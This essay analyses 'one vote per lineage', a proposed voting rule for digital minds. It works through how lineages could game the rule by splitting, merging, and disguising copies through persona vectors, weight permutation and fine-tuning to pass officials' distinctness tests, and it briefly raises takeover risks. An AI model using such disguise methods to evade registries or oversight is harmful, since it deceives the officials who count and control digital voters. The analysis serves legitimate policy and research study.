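# Splitting, disguising and merging digital minds to get around one vote per lineage

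## One vote per lineage and the copying problem it answers

One vote per lineage is a proposed voting rule for a society in which some voters are software. A mind and everything copied from it share a single vote, however many copies are running. The rule is meant to stop anyone from winning elections by copying themselves. No state lets an AI system vote, so the rule has never been used, and it has been discussed only in a few philosophy papers and some forum threads, most of which give it a paragraph or two. These sources explain fairly well why a society with digital voters would need such a rule, but they contain much less about how it would work or how voters would get around it.

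A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It could be an AI system or an emulation (also called an upload, or an "em"), which simulates a particular human brain faithfully enough to want what that person wanted. Both exist as data, so anyone with the data and enough hardware can copy them.

Today's AI systems store what they have learned in their weights, a very long list of numbers. An instance is one running copy of a mind, made by loading its weights onto a computer and running them. Loading the same weights onto a thousand computers makes a thousand instances, which start out identical and diverge only as far as their separate tasks and memories take them. Fine-tuning means training the existing weights further on new data, which may change the mind's behaviour slightly (a politer tone) or substantially (new skills, different values). A lineage is a founding mind together with every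 mind that the rule in force counts as its continuation or offshoot. Exact copies clearly belong. It is harder to say how much fine-tuning takes a mind out of the lineage, and the definition leaves that to whoever writes the rule.

### Why not one vote per instance?

The first problem is how quickly digital minds can be copied. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect that once a few digital minds exist, their number could grow exponentially or faster until hardware or some other limit stops it. Population changes that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. A copy also starts out as an adult, so no one has to raise it. If each of these minds has a vote, they gain political control under ordinary democratic principles, including control over welfare payments and the system of property rights.

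Copying AIs can change an electorate, as can a baby boom or a wave of immigration, but people who join in those ways disagree with one another, and nobody selected them for their opinions. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, observe that some AIs have goals that make no reference to themselves, such as "more forests" rather than "more for me". Copies of such an AI have identical motives, so a thousand of them would be a voting bloc from the first day.

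Suppose an electorate has 100 lineages. Ninety-nine consist of a single instance each, and the hundredth has 1,000 instances that agree about politics and want more influence. With one vote per instance, they cast 1,000 of the 1,099 votes, or 91 per cent. The others can respond effectively only by renting hardware and copying themselves too, after which the election mostly measures computing budgets. With one vote per lineage, the 1,000 instances share one of the 100 votes, in effect a thousandth of a vote each, and gain nothing by making another copy.

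In The Boston Globe's *Robots need civil rights too* (2017), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, described an AI that makes 10 million new versions of itself each second and asked whether every one of them should get a vote. His point was that constitutions rest on biological assumptions that nobody wrote down because nobody had met an exception. *Artificial Persons* (2026) identifies one such assumption in the slogan "one person, one vote", which presupposes that persons are discrete and easy to count. According to the paper, it is hard to see any clear answer to how many persons there are when an AI system can copy itself at will and merge with its copies or with other systems.

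One vote per lineage could help with that difficulty, since officials would count lineages instead of persons, but only if lineages are easier to count.

### The argument from human duplicates

An obvious complaint against any special rule for digital voters is that it discriminates against them. Shulman and Bostrom take this complaint seriously and propose two principles of non-discrimination. The first is that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status even if they run on different materials. The second is that such beings have the same moral status even if they came into existence in different ways. The second principle seems especially relevant to copies, which differ from their originals in little else.

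They answer by asking whether we would accept the same arrangement for humans in the same position. Suppose people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely restrict reproduction, perhaps through bonds or quotas, because otherwise any welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Now suppose people could make any number of exact duplicates of themselves. Shulman and Bostrom expect that constitutions would change, so that political contests were not decided by who could afford "the largest number of voting-clones". For example, people who created duplicates might have to share their own voting power with them. If we would accept that rule for humans who could duplicate themselves, it may also be acceptable for digital minds.

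This largely answers the charge of prejudice, because the restriction depends on the ability to duplicate, not on being made of silicon. It is a more limited defence of one vote per lineage, because the case concerns exact duplicates and doesn't directly address a fine-tuned offshoot with views of its own. It is also mainly an argument about what humans would tolerate. A person with eleven siblings gets a full vote, but the thousandth copy, which never asked to exist either, gets a thousandth of a vote because of a decision its original made.

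The 2023 *Propositions* contains two replies to this, though neither is aimed at it specifically. The first is that equal moral status does not require equal treatment in every respect, since there can be overriding practical reasons for a legal difference. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of copies made by illegal mass-replication, whose political power the law might limit to weaken the incentive to make them. The second is that related instances of an AI should perhaps have rights and responsibilities collectively. We already hold people responsible for what their younger selves did decades ago, and two instances of one AI may resemble each other more closely than a woman of seventy resembles herself at twenty.

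Whether the rule needs the practical justification depends on whether the 1,000 instances are one person or a thousand. If they are one person, one vote per lineage is the same as one person, one vote, and no copy has lost anything. If they are a thousand, the rule takes something from each of them and needs that justification. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) leave the question open, noting in a footnote that it may be unclear whether an exact or nearly exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. The case for sharing a vote is therefore strongest when a copy is first made, and weakens as the copy diverges from the original.

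### Change the franchise or regulate creation

By 2023 Bostrom and Shulman had reduced the problem to a choice. When it becomes possible to mass-produce minds "that reliably support any cause", society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the making of such minds. (They offer all their propositions "very tentatively", this one included.)

The second option had already been criticized on LessWrong, a discussion site. Stuart Armstrong's *Ideas wanted* (2013), posted there on 6 June, asked what would become of democracy in the world of ems that the economist Robin Hanson had described. One commenter argued that giving every instance a vote would force the state to ration copies, while anyone rich enough to run copies would badly want them. The result would be either a huge majority of unlicensed copies without rights or an illegal underworld of copies that the government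 brutally represses. The commenter compared this to copyright, which also tries to stop people from duplicating software, except that here the software would be sentient beings.

Sharing votes is a version of the first option, and it is attractive because it keeps copying legal but removes the political reward. A commenter in the same thread described how it could work. Everyone who has a vote today keeps it, and anyone who makes a copy, "electronic or flesh", divides their voting power with the copy. The total never changes, and if copies start out with their original's opinions, "the political landscape only moves when someone changes their mind".

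The comment does not specify how to divide the vote, and the method affects how much weight each member of the lineage has. Suppose each act of copying splits a vote evenly between the original and the copy. If every instance copies itself in each round, starting from one, then after ten rounds there are 1,024 instances with 1/1,024 of a vote each. But if only the original makes copies, ten of them one after another, the first copy gets half a vote, the second a quarter, and so on, until the original is left with 1/1,024. The shares add up to one in both cases, so the lineage gains nothing, but in the second case the first copy has as much weight as all its relatives together. A single vote held by the whole lineage avoids this imbalance, but the members must then agree on how to cast it.

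When someone in the thread proposed that an illegal clone should take over its maker's legal rights, another commenter asked about a person who makes 100 clones before anyone intervenes. Each would get a hundredth of the property and of the guaranteed minimum income, which "may be too little to survive on". A hundredth of a vote doesn't threaten anyone's survival, which is one reason to treat voting separately from the other rights that copies might share. Someone else asked whether an em running at ten times normal speed should have ten times the voting power, since a four-year term of government would last it forty subjective years. One vote per lineage would give the em no extra voting power for its speed.

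The clearest statement of the lineage rule came ten years later, in a proposal for uploaded humans. RogerDearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, proposed to count "the original biological individual". If uploading destroys the brain, the upload inherits the person's vote. If that upload then duplicates itself, the copies still have only one vote between them and need a rule for splitting or assigning it. If the biological person survives, they share the vote with their upload. The rule is easy to administer because it depends on a human birth, which states already register and nobody can repeat at will.

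RogerDearnaley presents this as a solution for uploads and rightly contrasts their situation with that of AIs, which have no birth to count from. One could date an AI system's founding from a training run, the release of a finished model, or a fine-tune that gave it a recognisable character, and each choice would place a different set of systems in its lineage.

### Doubts about digital voters

Plenty of people would stop well before this point. There is considerable disagreement, as Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge, about what makes a system conscious and about what gives it moral status, and someone who thinks that no AI has interests of its own will see no reason to give one a vote. Others accept that digital minds might matter and still balk at the franchise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects that digital people will by default have no legally protected rights at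 all. It sees a case for letting them own property, make contracts and even sue humans, but warns that some rights could ease a takeover by giving digital people more legitimate power. *Personhood for digital minds is good*, a LessWrong post, is keener on markets and just as wary of ballots. It would grant economic rights now and hold back the vote, because we lack the tools to deal with "sybil attacks from copied minds". (In a sybil attack, one party poses as many.)

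Some commenters on *Ideas wanted* went further. One did not see why a democracy of ems made sense. Equal rights suit humans, this commenter argued, because humans are so alike in their abilities and needs, and ems could vary far more. Another wanted the state to ban running copies and permit only frozen backups.

Experts do not expect the public to be enthusiastic either. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked a panel of them how much support digital minds would have ten years after the first one was created. Their median guess was that 50 per cent of citizens would support basic protection from harm for such minds, and 30 per cent would support civil rights beyond that. Guesses varied widely among the 50 people who answered. Support for voting might well be lower still, because "civil rights" covers other rights too.

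Unlike the other objections, the sybil objection would go away if we had a good enough rule. The objection is that we lack such a rule, and one vote per lineage is a candidate.

### Where the rule can be gamed

A society that gave digital minds one vote per lineage would still have to decide which minds belong to the same lineage and when a new lineage begins.

Read strictly, the 2013 proposal never creates new votes and only divides existing ones. This prevents fraud, but it also excludes every honest newcomer, such as an AI trained from scratch that resembles no existing voter. A society that wants to admit newcomers has to grant a new vote to a mind that founds a new lineage, which gives other minds a reason to pose as founders.

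If the lineage with 1,000 instances in the earlier example can get 99 of them recognised as founders of separate lineages, it will hold 100 votes against the other side's 99 and win every two-way contest. This is lineage splitting, and there are two main ways to attempt it. The easier way is manufactured divergence, which means fine-tuning a copy until it looks different on whatever measure the officials use, without changing its politics, and then registering it as unrelated. In 2013, the commenter who suggested that new copies should wait for their votes until they had diverged from the original added that a required percentage of divergence "would be too easy to hack", and someone replied that ems could be designed not to diverge.

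The more expensive way is to train a new mind from scratch. The lineage starts from new random weights and trains the mind to think and vote as its members do. The new mind may be as reliable an ally as any copy, but none of its weights come from the old ones, and a registry of who copied whom would have no entry for it.

The third tactic, merging, combines two or more minds, or whole lineages, into one. If the merged mind may keep all its parts' votes, the large lineage can leave its 1,000 instances as they are and absorb other lineages. Absorbing fifty willing lineages would give it 51 of the 100 votes, a majority, without creating any new minds for the officials to examine.

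## Why any cap on a lineage's votes rewards splitting

One vote per lineage removes the reward for copying but creates one for splitting. A milder rule, such as one that gives large lineages more votes than small ones but fewer votes per member, has the same problem. As long as votes depend only on a lineage's size, any rule that makes copying pointless will reward lineages for splitting.

### The arithmetic of splitting and merging

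Let v(n) be the number of votes held by a lineage with n members. One vote per instance means v(n) = n, and one vote per lineage means v(n) = 1 for every n. Assume that the members agree about politics, so they care only about their total number of votes, and that officials accept any division into separate lineages that the members register.

A lineage with a + b members can register a of them as one lineage and b as another. It held v(a + b) votes before and holds v(a) + v(b) afterwards. So splitting never pays only if, for all a and b,

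v(a + b) ≥ v(a) + v(b).

Two lineages that merge make the same trade in reverse, so merging never pays only if

v(a + b) ≤ v(a) + v(b).

A rule that meets both conditions must have v(a + b) = v(a) + v(b). Then v(2) = v(1) + v(1) = 2·v(1), v(3) = v(2) + v(1) = 3·v(1), and so on up to v(n) = n·v(1). If a lone mind has one vote, then v(n) = n, which is one vote per instance, the rule that one vote per lineage was supposed to replace.

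Any fixed cap on a lineage's votes fails the condition on splitting once the lineage is large enough. A lineage of n members can split into n lone minds with v(1) votes each, so a rule that deters splitting must give the intact lineage at least n·v(1) votes. If a lone mind has one vote and no lineage may have more than 50, a lineage gains votes by splitting when it reaches 51 members at the latest. The conflict between deterring copying and deterring splitting begins with the first copy. v(2) must be no larger than v(1) to make copying pointless, but at least twice v(1) to make splitting pointless, which is possible only if v(1) is zero and nobody votes.

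The table compares five rules for 100 like-minded members, who can register as one lineage, as four, or as 100.

| Rule | One lineage of 100 | Four lineages of 25 | 100 lineages of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per lineage | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| One vote per member, up to 10 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Square root of membership | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| One vote per instance | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Square of membership | 10,000 | 2,500 | 100 |

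The last column is the same in every row because a group that splits completely gets one vote per member under any of these rules. A cap therefore restrains only the lineages that register honestly or get caught. The square-root rule weakens the incentive to split but doesn't remove it, because splitting into k equal groups multiplies the votes by the square root of k. The squared rule does deter splitting, but a lineage that doubles its membership quadruples its votes, so the rule rewards copying even more than one vote per instance does. It also rewards merging, since two lineages of ten members have a total of 200 votes if they stay separate and 400 if they merge.

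Election results depend on shares of the vote. If one lineage in the electorate of 100 splits into k pieces under one vote per lineage, it holds k of 99 + k votes. Two pieces hold 2 of 101, almost double the original 1 per cent. Twenty pieces hold 20 of 119, or 17 per cent, and it takes 100 pieces to reach the majority described earlier. Each extra piece adds a little less than the one before, but the share keeps rising towards 100 per cent. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives the same formula for someone who floods a news feed with near-identical posts.

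Merging, by contrast, loses a vote under this rule, because two lineages with one vote each become one lineage with one vote. The takeover by absorbing fifty lineages works only if the merged mind keeps its parts' votes. That exception could also let a lineage split, merge and split again, gaining a new vote each time.

### Dividing a bankrupt estate

Economists have studied the same trade-off in claims problems. A bankrupt firm owes its creditors more than it has, and a rule must divide what is left according to their claims. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) describes three standard rules. Proportional division pays all creditors the same fraction of their claims. Constrained equal awards pays everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than their claim. Constrained equal losses makes everyone lose the same amount, except that nobody's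 payment falls below zero.

The voting problem fits this frame quite closely. Suppose the estate is 100 votes and each of 100 lineages claims one vote per member. Ninety-nine lineages have one member each, and the last has 1,000. Constrained equal awards gives every lineage one vote, the same result as one vote per lineage. Proportional division gives the large lineage about 91 votes, the same share it would have under one vote per instance. Constrained equal losses gives it all 100.

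Creditors can gain by splitting or merging their claims, much as lineages can by splitting or merging. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, use an example with claims of 1, 3 and 3 on a firm worth 6. Under constrained equal awards, the creditors get 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If one of the larger creditors splits its claim into two claims of 1.5, both are paid in full, and it gains 0.5 at the expense of the other large creditor. Under constrained equal losses, the same split would lose money, but merging would gain it. The two larger creditors get 5.33 between them if they claim separately and 5.5 if they pool their claims. Under proportional division, every claim is paid at six-sevenths of its value, so creditors gain nothing by splitting or merging.

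Ju and his co-authors trace the history of the theorem that no other rule does as well. O'Neill proved in 1982 that only proportional division is proof against both merging and splitting, given four further conditions: the rule must pay out the whole estate, ignore claimants' names, respond continuously to changes in the claims, and give the same awards whether or not people with a claim of zero are present. Chun later showed that the last condition is unnecessary. *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (de Frutos 1999) replaced the conditions about names and continuity with the much weaker one that nobody's award is negative. Ju and colleagues weakened this further, to a mild limit on how much awards can vary, and showed that the rule only has to prevent gains from merging or splitting by pairs. Their version needs at least three potential claimants.

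These extra conditions rule out strange functions that satisfy v(a + b) = v(a) + v(b) without being proportional. Such functions can exist because a claim can be any amount of money. A lineage has a whole number of members, so the short argument above needs no such condition.

*Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems* (Calleja and Llerena Garrés, 2022) shows that even if only identical claimants can merge or split, proportional division is still the only rule that resists both. The result requires claims to be positive rational numbers, as headcounts are.

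A compromise between constrained equal awards and proportional division doesn't prevent splitting either. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (Schlegel 2026) describes a family of rules, set by a single parameter, that runs from constrained equal awards through proportional division to constrained equal losses. Rules on the equal-awards side deter merging but not splitting, rules on the equal-losses side deter splitting but not merging, and only proportional division deters both. Rules closer to equal awards also divide more evenly, so any rule in this family that treats large and small claimants more equally than proportional division does is open to splitting.

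The TAL rules, named after a division in the Talmud, are another family that joins the same two endpoints. They behave differently but are no more useful here. Zumer and colleagues report that each rule deters merging when the estate, as a fraction of the total claims, is below some threshold, and deters splitting when it is above that threshold. If the number of votes is fixed and every copy adds to the claims, the fraction keeps falling, so copying would eventually push nearly any rule in the family out of the range where it deters splitting.

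### Seats for parties that merge or split

Parliaments divide seats in whole numbers, so even a proportional system has to round, and the rounding can favour one big party or two small ones. Balinski and Young (1977), in *Stability, Coalitions, and Schisms in Proportional Representation Systems*, examined which of these each rounding method favours.

They concentrate on divisor methods, which allocate seats one at a time. A party with p votes and a seats has priority p/d(a) for the next seat, where d(a) increases with a, and the seat goes to the party with the highest priority. The Jefferson method, better known in Europe as d'Hondt, uses d(a) = a + 1. The method of smallest divisors uses d(a) = a, which gives a party without a seat infinite priority, so every party gets its first seat before any party gets a second.

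Balinski and Young say that a method encourages coalitions if a merged party never gets fewer seats than its parts would get separately, and encourages schisms if the merged party never gets more, allowing for ties in both cases. They report that the Jefferson method is the only divisor method that encourages coalitions and always gives each party at least its exact proportional share rounded down. They also report that smallest divisors is the only divisor method that encourages schisms and never gives a party more than its exact share rounded up.

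A small example shows both tendencies. Three parties with 62, 28 and 10 votes compete for five seats. The Jefferson method gives them 4, 1 and 0 seats. If the two smaller parties merge, they get two seats together instead of one. The smallest divisors method gives the three parties 3, 1 and 1 seats. If the smallest party splits into two parties with 5 votes each, those two get two of the five seats with a tenth of the vote.

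Balinski and Young call a method stable if a merger of two parties never changes their total by more than one seat. Both of these methods are stable, but some divisor methods are not. In one of their examples, with six parties and 36 seats, two parties gain four seats by merging when d(a) = a + 6. Under a stable method, splitting in two gains a party at most one seat, so it has to split repeatedly to gain many. Each split requires a human party to find new leaders and names, and confuses its supporters. Copies that agree about everything might find splitting much easier, and one vote per lineage guarantees each new piece a vote, just as smallest divisors guarantees each party a seat.

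### Treating a vote as a stock

A creditor who splits a claim of 3 into two claims of 1.5 doesn't increase the total debt, but a mind that copies itself adds a member to its lineage. Any rule that counts members therefore lets it create new claims. Under proportional division, no one gains by splitting or merging existing claims, but a lineage can still gain by copying if claims are headcounts.

The remedy is to stop counting members and treat each vote as a fixed amount that copying divides, as proposed in the 2013 LessWrong thread. Under this rule, called vote conservation, each mind's share of a vote corresponds to a creditor's claim.

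The argument about v(n) doesn't apply here because the number of members no longer determines the number of votes. If a lineage of 1,000 with one vote registers as 20 lineages of 50, each has a twentieth of a vote and together they still have one of the 100 votes, so the lineage gains nothing by splitting. Lineages gain nothing by merging either.

A rule that splits a mind's vote with its copies also has to return a copy's share when the copy is shut down. Otherwise, an honest mind would lose voting power by using temporary copies for work. If it gave half its vote to a new copy for each week-long job and never got that half back, it would have a thirty-second of a vote after five jobs.

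A more serious problem with applying conservation only to digital voters is that their share of the vote shrinks as the human electorate grows. Existing democracies give a new vote to every citizen who comes of age. If humans and digital minds hold 50 votes each, and the human electorate then doubles while the number of digital votes stays fixed, the digital share falls from a half to a third, even if the number of digital minds has grown a hundredfold. Extending the rule to human children would treat both groups alike, but parents would then have to give up part of their votes when their children reached eighteen, and it is hard to imagine any electorate agreeing to that.

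Once a society grants new votes to digital newcomers, a lineage can gain voting power only by obtaining one of those votes. Suppose the lineage that registered as 20 pieces gets one of them recognised as the founder of a new lineage. That piece exchanges its twentieth of a vote for a whole one, and the group now holds 1.95 votes. If all 20 succeed, the group holds 20 of 119 votes, the same as without conservation. Conservation makes splitting worthless as long as officials can tell an offshoot from a founder, so it depends entirely on how the society defines a new lineage.

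### Equal weight and equal power

Conservation keeps a lineage's total weight constant, but weight is not quite the same as power. Game theorists study the difference in weighted voting games, in which each player has a weight and a proposal passes if its supporters' combined weight reaches a quota. If the players join a coalition one by one, a player's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that player's arrival brings the total up to the quota. The Banzhaf index is instead based on the number of possible coalitions in which a player's support is decisive, compared with the other players' numbers.

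Bachrach and Elkind began to work out in 2008 how much power a player could gain on the Shapley–Shubik index by splitting its weight, and Aziz and Paterson did the same for the Banzhaf index in *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009). The four combined and extended their results in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014). In their simplest example, three players have weight 2 each and the quota is 6, so a proposal needs all three, and each has a third of the power on both indices. If one of them splits into two players with weight 1, the proposal needs all four, and each has a quarter of the power, so the player that split now has half. The same split cuts the player's Shapley–Shubik power from a third to a sixth if the quota is 5, and doesn't change its power if the quota is 4.

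These examples show the limits for three players. In a game with n players, splitting into two can multiply a player's Shapley–Shubik power by at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than 2, and by no less than 2/(n + 1). It can at most double a player's Banzhaf power. A player may also struggle to find a good split, because deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. But Aziz and colleagues show that the problem is manageable when the weights are fairly small whole numbers, so this difficulty is a weak defence against splitting.

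A later paper, *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021), allows several large players to split into many identities at once. Their combined Shapley–Shubik power never exceeds twice their share of the weight. The ratio of power to share has no finite bound under the Banzhaf index.

These results are less worrying for an ordinary election than they look. Both indices treat the pieces as separate players who might disagree. If the two pieces with weight 1 always vote together, every proposal passes or fails exactly as it did before the split, and the pair keeps the veto the original player had. The gain is real only where something other than the vote depends on the number of players or their measured power. Aziz and colleagues consider such a case, since they treat the indices as a way of dividing payments. A lineage could profit in the same way if each registered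 lineage had its own committee seat, right to nominate candidates or place in coalition talks, so conservation would have to cover these privileges as well as votes.

### When extra identities are free

If officials can't tell founders from offshoots at all, anyone can have as many fresh votes as they like. A better way of counting ballots might still produce a sensible result. Theorists call a voting rule false-name-proof if no voter can gain by casting extra votes under other names. They also ask for participation, meaning no voter does better by not voting, and neutrality, meaning the rule treats all options alike.

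Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2007) identifies every rule that has all three properties, among rules that ignore voters' names and may use chance. With some fixed probability, such a rule ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and picks the one that every voter prefers, or flips a fair coin between them if the voters disagree.

No other rules qualify, and these are almost useless. With two options, if a million voters prefer one and a single voter prefers the other, each option wins half the time. Even unanimous support helps little when there are many options. With ten candidates, the one everybody likes best appears in 9 of the 45 pairs, so it wins at most one time in five.

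Conitzer lets a voter cast extra votes that differ from the first. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, consider only extra votes that are exact duplicates, and only rules that don't use chance. They prove that no such rule has all three properties if voters may rank the options in any order. False-name-proofness means that adding a duplicate of an existing vote can't improve the result for the voter who cast it, and participation means that it can't make the result worse for them. Since voters in this model are never indifferent between two options, the result must stay the same. Under a rule with these two properties, the result can therefore depend on which opinions people hold but not on how many people hold them, so 99 votes against 1 must give the same result as 1 against 1.

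An ordinary majority vote also needs a coin toss or some bias towards one side to settle a tie of 1 against 1. Ties are rare in ordinary elections, but under these rules any disagreement between two options amounts to a tie.

Rules that give up neutrality can do a little more. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite an earlier result by Fioravanti and Massó about choosing any number of items from a list, where whether a voter likes an item doesn't depend on which others are chosen. Some false-name-proof rules for this problem also give voters no reason to misreport their preferences and allow any combination of items to be chosen. Under these rules, each item needs either one supporter or everyone's support. Any single voter can therefore push through the first kind of item or block the second, and no item is decided by majority.

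*Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) showed that, in a choice between two options, a voting rule can again take account of majorities if extra votes cost something. As long as extra votes are free, no method of counting can make up for a registry that fails to recognise offshoots. Officials have to stop a false founder before it receives a ballot, using a test that a lightly edited copy cannot pass.

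## Trivial edits presented as new minds

The obvious test for a new mind is for officials to compare the applicant with every registered mind and reject it if it differs from any of them by less than a minimum amount.

Manufactured divergence can defeat this test. The maker copies a mind, works out which of the copy's traits decide its vote, and changes only the others until the copy passes, perhaps running the officials' test in private after each change. It then registers the copy as the founder of a new lineage and gains another vote. The copy has no reason to object, since it still wants whatever its maker wants.

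The applicant differs from the original mind in real ways that don't affect how it votes, so it can answer every question about its traits truthfully, unlike someone who votes under a dead neighbour's name.

The commenter on *Ideas wanted* who called such a test too easy to hack didn't say how, but another commenter's argument suggests a way. Human children already tend to share their parents' politics, and ems could design their diverged copies far more precisely than people can raise children. This commenter argued that ems would also have more reason to vote as families, because their generations would be so short that lineages that stick together would quickly outbreed the rest.

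### The favourite-colour objection

In a later exchange on LessWrong, in a running page of brief posts called *galathir s shortform*, galathir suggested "compressibility weightings" as a defence against sybil attacks. A voter who closely resembles other voters would count for less. Compression shrinks a file by storing repeated material only once, so two nearly identical minds take up little more room than one. galathir also worried about a race to the bottom. Simpler minds need less computing power, so whoever wants the most copies has a reason to simplify the mind being copied, and the views that win might not "capture the richness of humanity".

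Someone replied that a movement could separate its members' important traits from their unimportant ones and change the unimportant ones at random in each copy. One example was to "randomly choose your new favorite color". This would make the movement more psychologically diverse without risking its goals.

Random choices can defeat compression because random data has no repetition to remove. Suppose a mind consists of 100 yes-or-no traits, and 100 copies share 3 of them and set the other 97 by coin toss. The copies take 10,000 bits to store separately and 9,703 to store together, because the 3 shared traits need to be stored only once. If votes were proportional to compressed size, and 100 unrelated minds got 100 votes, the copies would get about 97.

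The answer in the thread was that a complex political view would still reveal the copies, since minds that share it have a lot of information in common. That is true of complex views. If 60 of the 100 traits expressed the shared politics, the copies would compress to 4,060 bits and get about 41 votes. But a lineage that cares only about one subsidy or one court case has very little shared information to disguise, and any clone-robust weighting (a formula that makes near-duplicates share influence) depends on a choice about which resemblances should count.

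### Counting minds that differ and vote alike

A fixed minimum difference fails badly in the same 100-trait example. Suppose 3 of the traits decide how a mind votes, and a new mind must differ from every registered mind in at least 20. A lineage that wants as many votes as possible for its own politics keeps those 3 fixed and varies the other 97.

A digital mind can get 16 votes with almost no effort. It divides 80 of the 97 traits into four blocks of 20. Each copy keeps or reverses each block, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, including the original mind. Any two of the 16 differ in at least one whole block of 20 traits, so the officials must accept them all.

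Far more than 16 would fit. The Gilbert–Varshamov bound, a result from coding theory, guarantees a minimum number. Engineers use it to find how many messages they can make that are different enough that a few transmission errors can't turn one into another. A cheating lineage similarly needs to know how many sufficiently different minds it can make.

Imagine a list of every possible setting of the 97 free traits. It has 2^97 entries, about 1.6 × 10^29. The lineage registers one of them and crosses out that entry and every other that differs from it in 19 traits or fewer. There are C(97,i) ways to choose which i traits to change, so it crosses out the sum of C(97,i) for i from 0 to 19, about 9.1 × 10^19 entries. Then it registers any entry still on the list and does the same again. No registration removes more entries than the first did, so the list lasts for at least

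2^97 ÷ [C(97,0) + C(97,1) + … + C(97,19)] ≈ 1.7 billion

registrations. All 1.7 billion minds count as different from one another, and all of them vote the same way.

Each voter already registered removes at most as many entries from the list as one false founder would, so an electorate of 100 takes away at most 100 of the lineage's 1.7 billion places.

The lineage doesn't have to keep a list, because it can choose traits at random. In the electorate of 100 lineages, it needs 99 false founders to outvote everyone else. If it sets their 97 free traits, such as favourite colour, by tossing coins, the chance that any false founder comes too close to another, or to an existing voter, is less than one in 100,000.

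Officials could require more difference, but they would soon be rejecting honest newcomers. On an empty register, the bound still guarantees room for about 21,000 like-minded founders with a minimum of 30 differences, but only 30 founders with a minimum of 40. If honest minds' traits were as random as coin tosses, a newcomer facing 100 unrelated voters at a minimum of 40 would be too close to at least one of them about five times in six. A cheat can search the register for a gap and edit a copy to fit it, but an honest mind has to register with the traits it already has.

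A minimum difference of 50 traits would be absurd, because the entire register could then hold at most 200 minds, whatever their politics. This limit comes from a companion result, the Plotkin bound. Up to 32 of those minds could still share the same three political traits.

The officials do better when more of a mind's traits decide its votes. If 60 traits did, only 40 would be free to vary, and at most 80 like-minded minds could differ from one another by 20 traits. That is far fewer than 1.7 billion, but the rule allows a lineage only one vote.

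Officials cannot judge whether an edited copy is a new mind by counting every trait equally. Satosi Watanabe's "ugly duckling theorem" of 1969 shows that if one counts the properties on a finite list, plus every property that can be defined by combining them with "and", "or" and "not", any two different objects share exactly as many properties as any other two. By that measure, a copy with a new favourite colour is no more similar to its original than a stranger is. Officials therefore have to decide which traits matter more, and if they publish their list, cheats will know what to edit.

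The example makes cheating easier in one way, because it assumes that a maker can change 97 traits without disturbing the other 3. This assumption is less safe for real AI systems, and how safe it is depends on what the maker edits.

### Editing the weights, the persona or the training

A maker can change a mind's stored weights without changing its behaviour. An artificial neural network is made of layers of units called neurons, and the order of the neurons within an ordinary layer doesn't matter. If someone swaps two neurons along with their connections, the network gives the same output for every input, but some weights are stored in different places in the file. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 possible orders, a number with 2,568 digits. A registry that compared files entry by entry could therefore find almost every entry changed, even though the mind thinks and votes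 exactly as before.

Reordering a mind's internal components is the edit least likely to change how the copy votes, and the easiest for a competent registry to catch. Officials can put the same questions to the original and the copy and see identical answers, or use statistical tests of shared ancestry that allow for reordering.

To fool officials who compare behaviour, the maker has to change how the copy acts, and the easiest way is to give it a new persona. Researchers use "persona" loosely for traits, roles and characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) treats a persona as a behavioural disposition, such as a tendency to flatter. The maker can describe the persona in the model's standing instructions, which takes minutes and changes no weights.

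It can also adjust the model's internal activity. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes how to find such an adjustment for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small language model. The researchers collected pairs of responses, one meant to be altruistic and one not, and a second model rated each response's altruism from 0 to 100. They kept the pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. For each layer of the network, they averaged the activity over all the word-pieces in each response, subtracted the unaltruistic average from the altruistic one, and took the mean of these differences across all the pairs. This gives a list of numbers for each layer, called a persona vector. Adding a multiple of the vector to the layer's activity as the model runs pushes the model towards altruism, and subtracting it pushes the other way.

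This method covers many traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) works with 53 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Not all of these traits are cosmetic. A more altruistic copy may well vote differently on welfare, so the maker would have to stick to traits such as formality or a fondness for jokes.

Light fine-tuning goes further, because it changes the weights, so the change stays with the copy wherever it runs. It also takes little computing power. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports fine-tuning four models on single political topics with one graphics processor. But fine-tuning is the edit most likely to change things the maker meant to leave alone.

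### Do the votes stay put?

Changing a seemingly safe trait such as musical taste can also shift a model's politics. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 100 questions about music, such as a request for a song for a long drive. One version learned to answer with country music and another with pop, indie and hip-hop. The training data mentioned no parties, politicians or policies, but the two versions moved in opposite political directions on subjects unrelated to music.

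Some of the changes were large. On 85 prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for extremity. The original model scored 0.09 and the country-music version 0.65. A lineage that disguised its copies by giving them a taste for country music might therefore end up with copies that oppose it.

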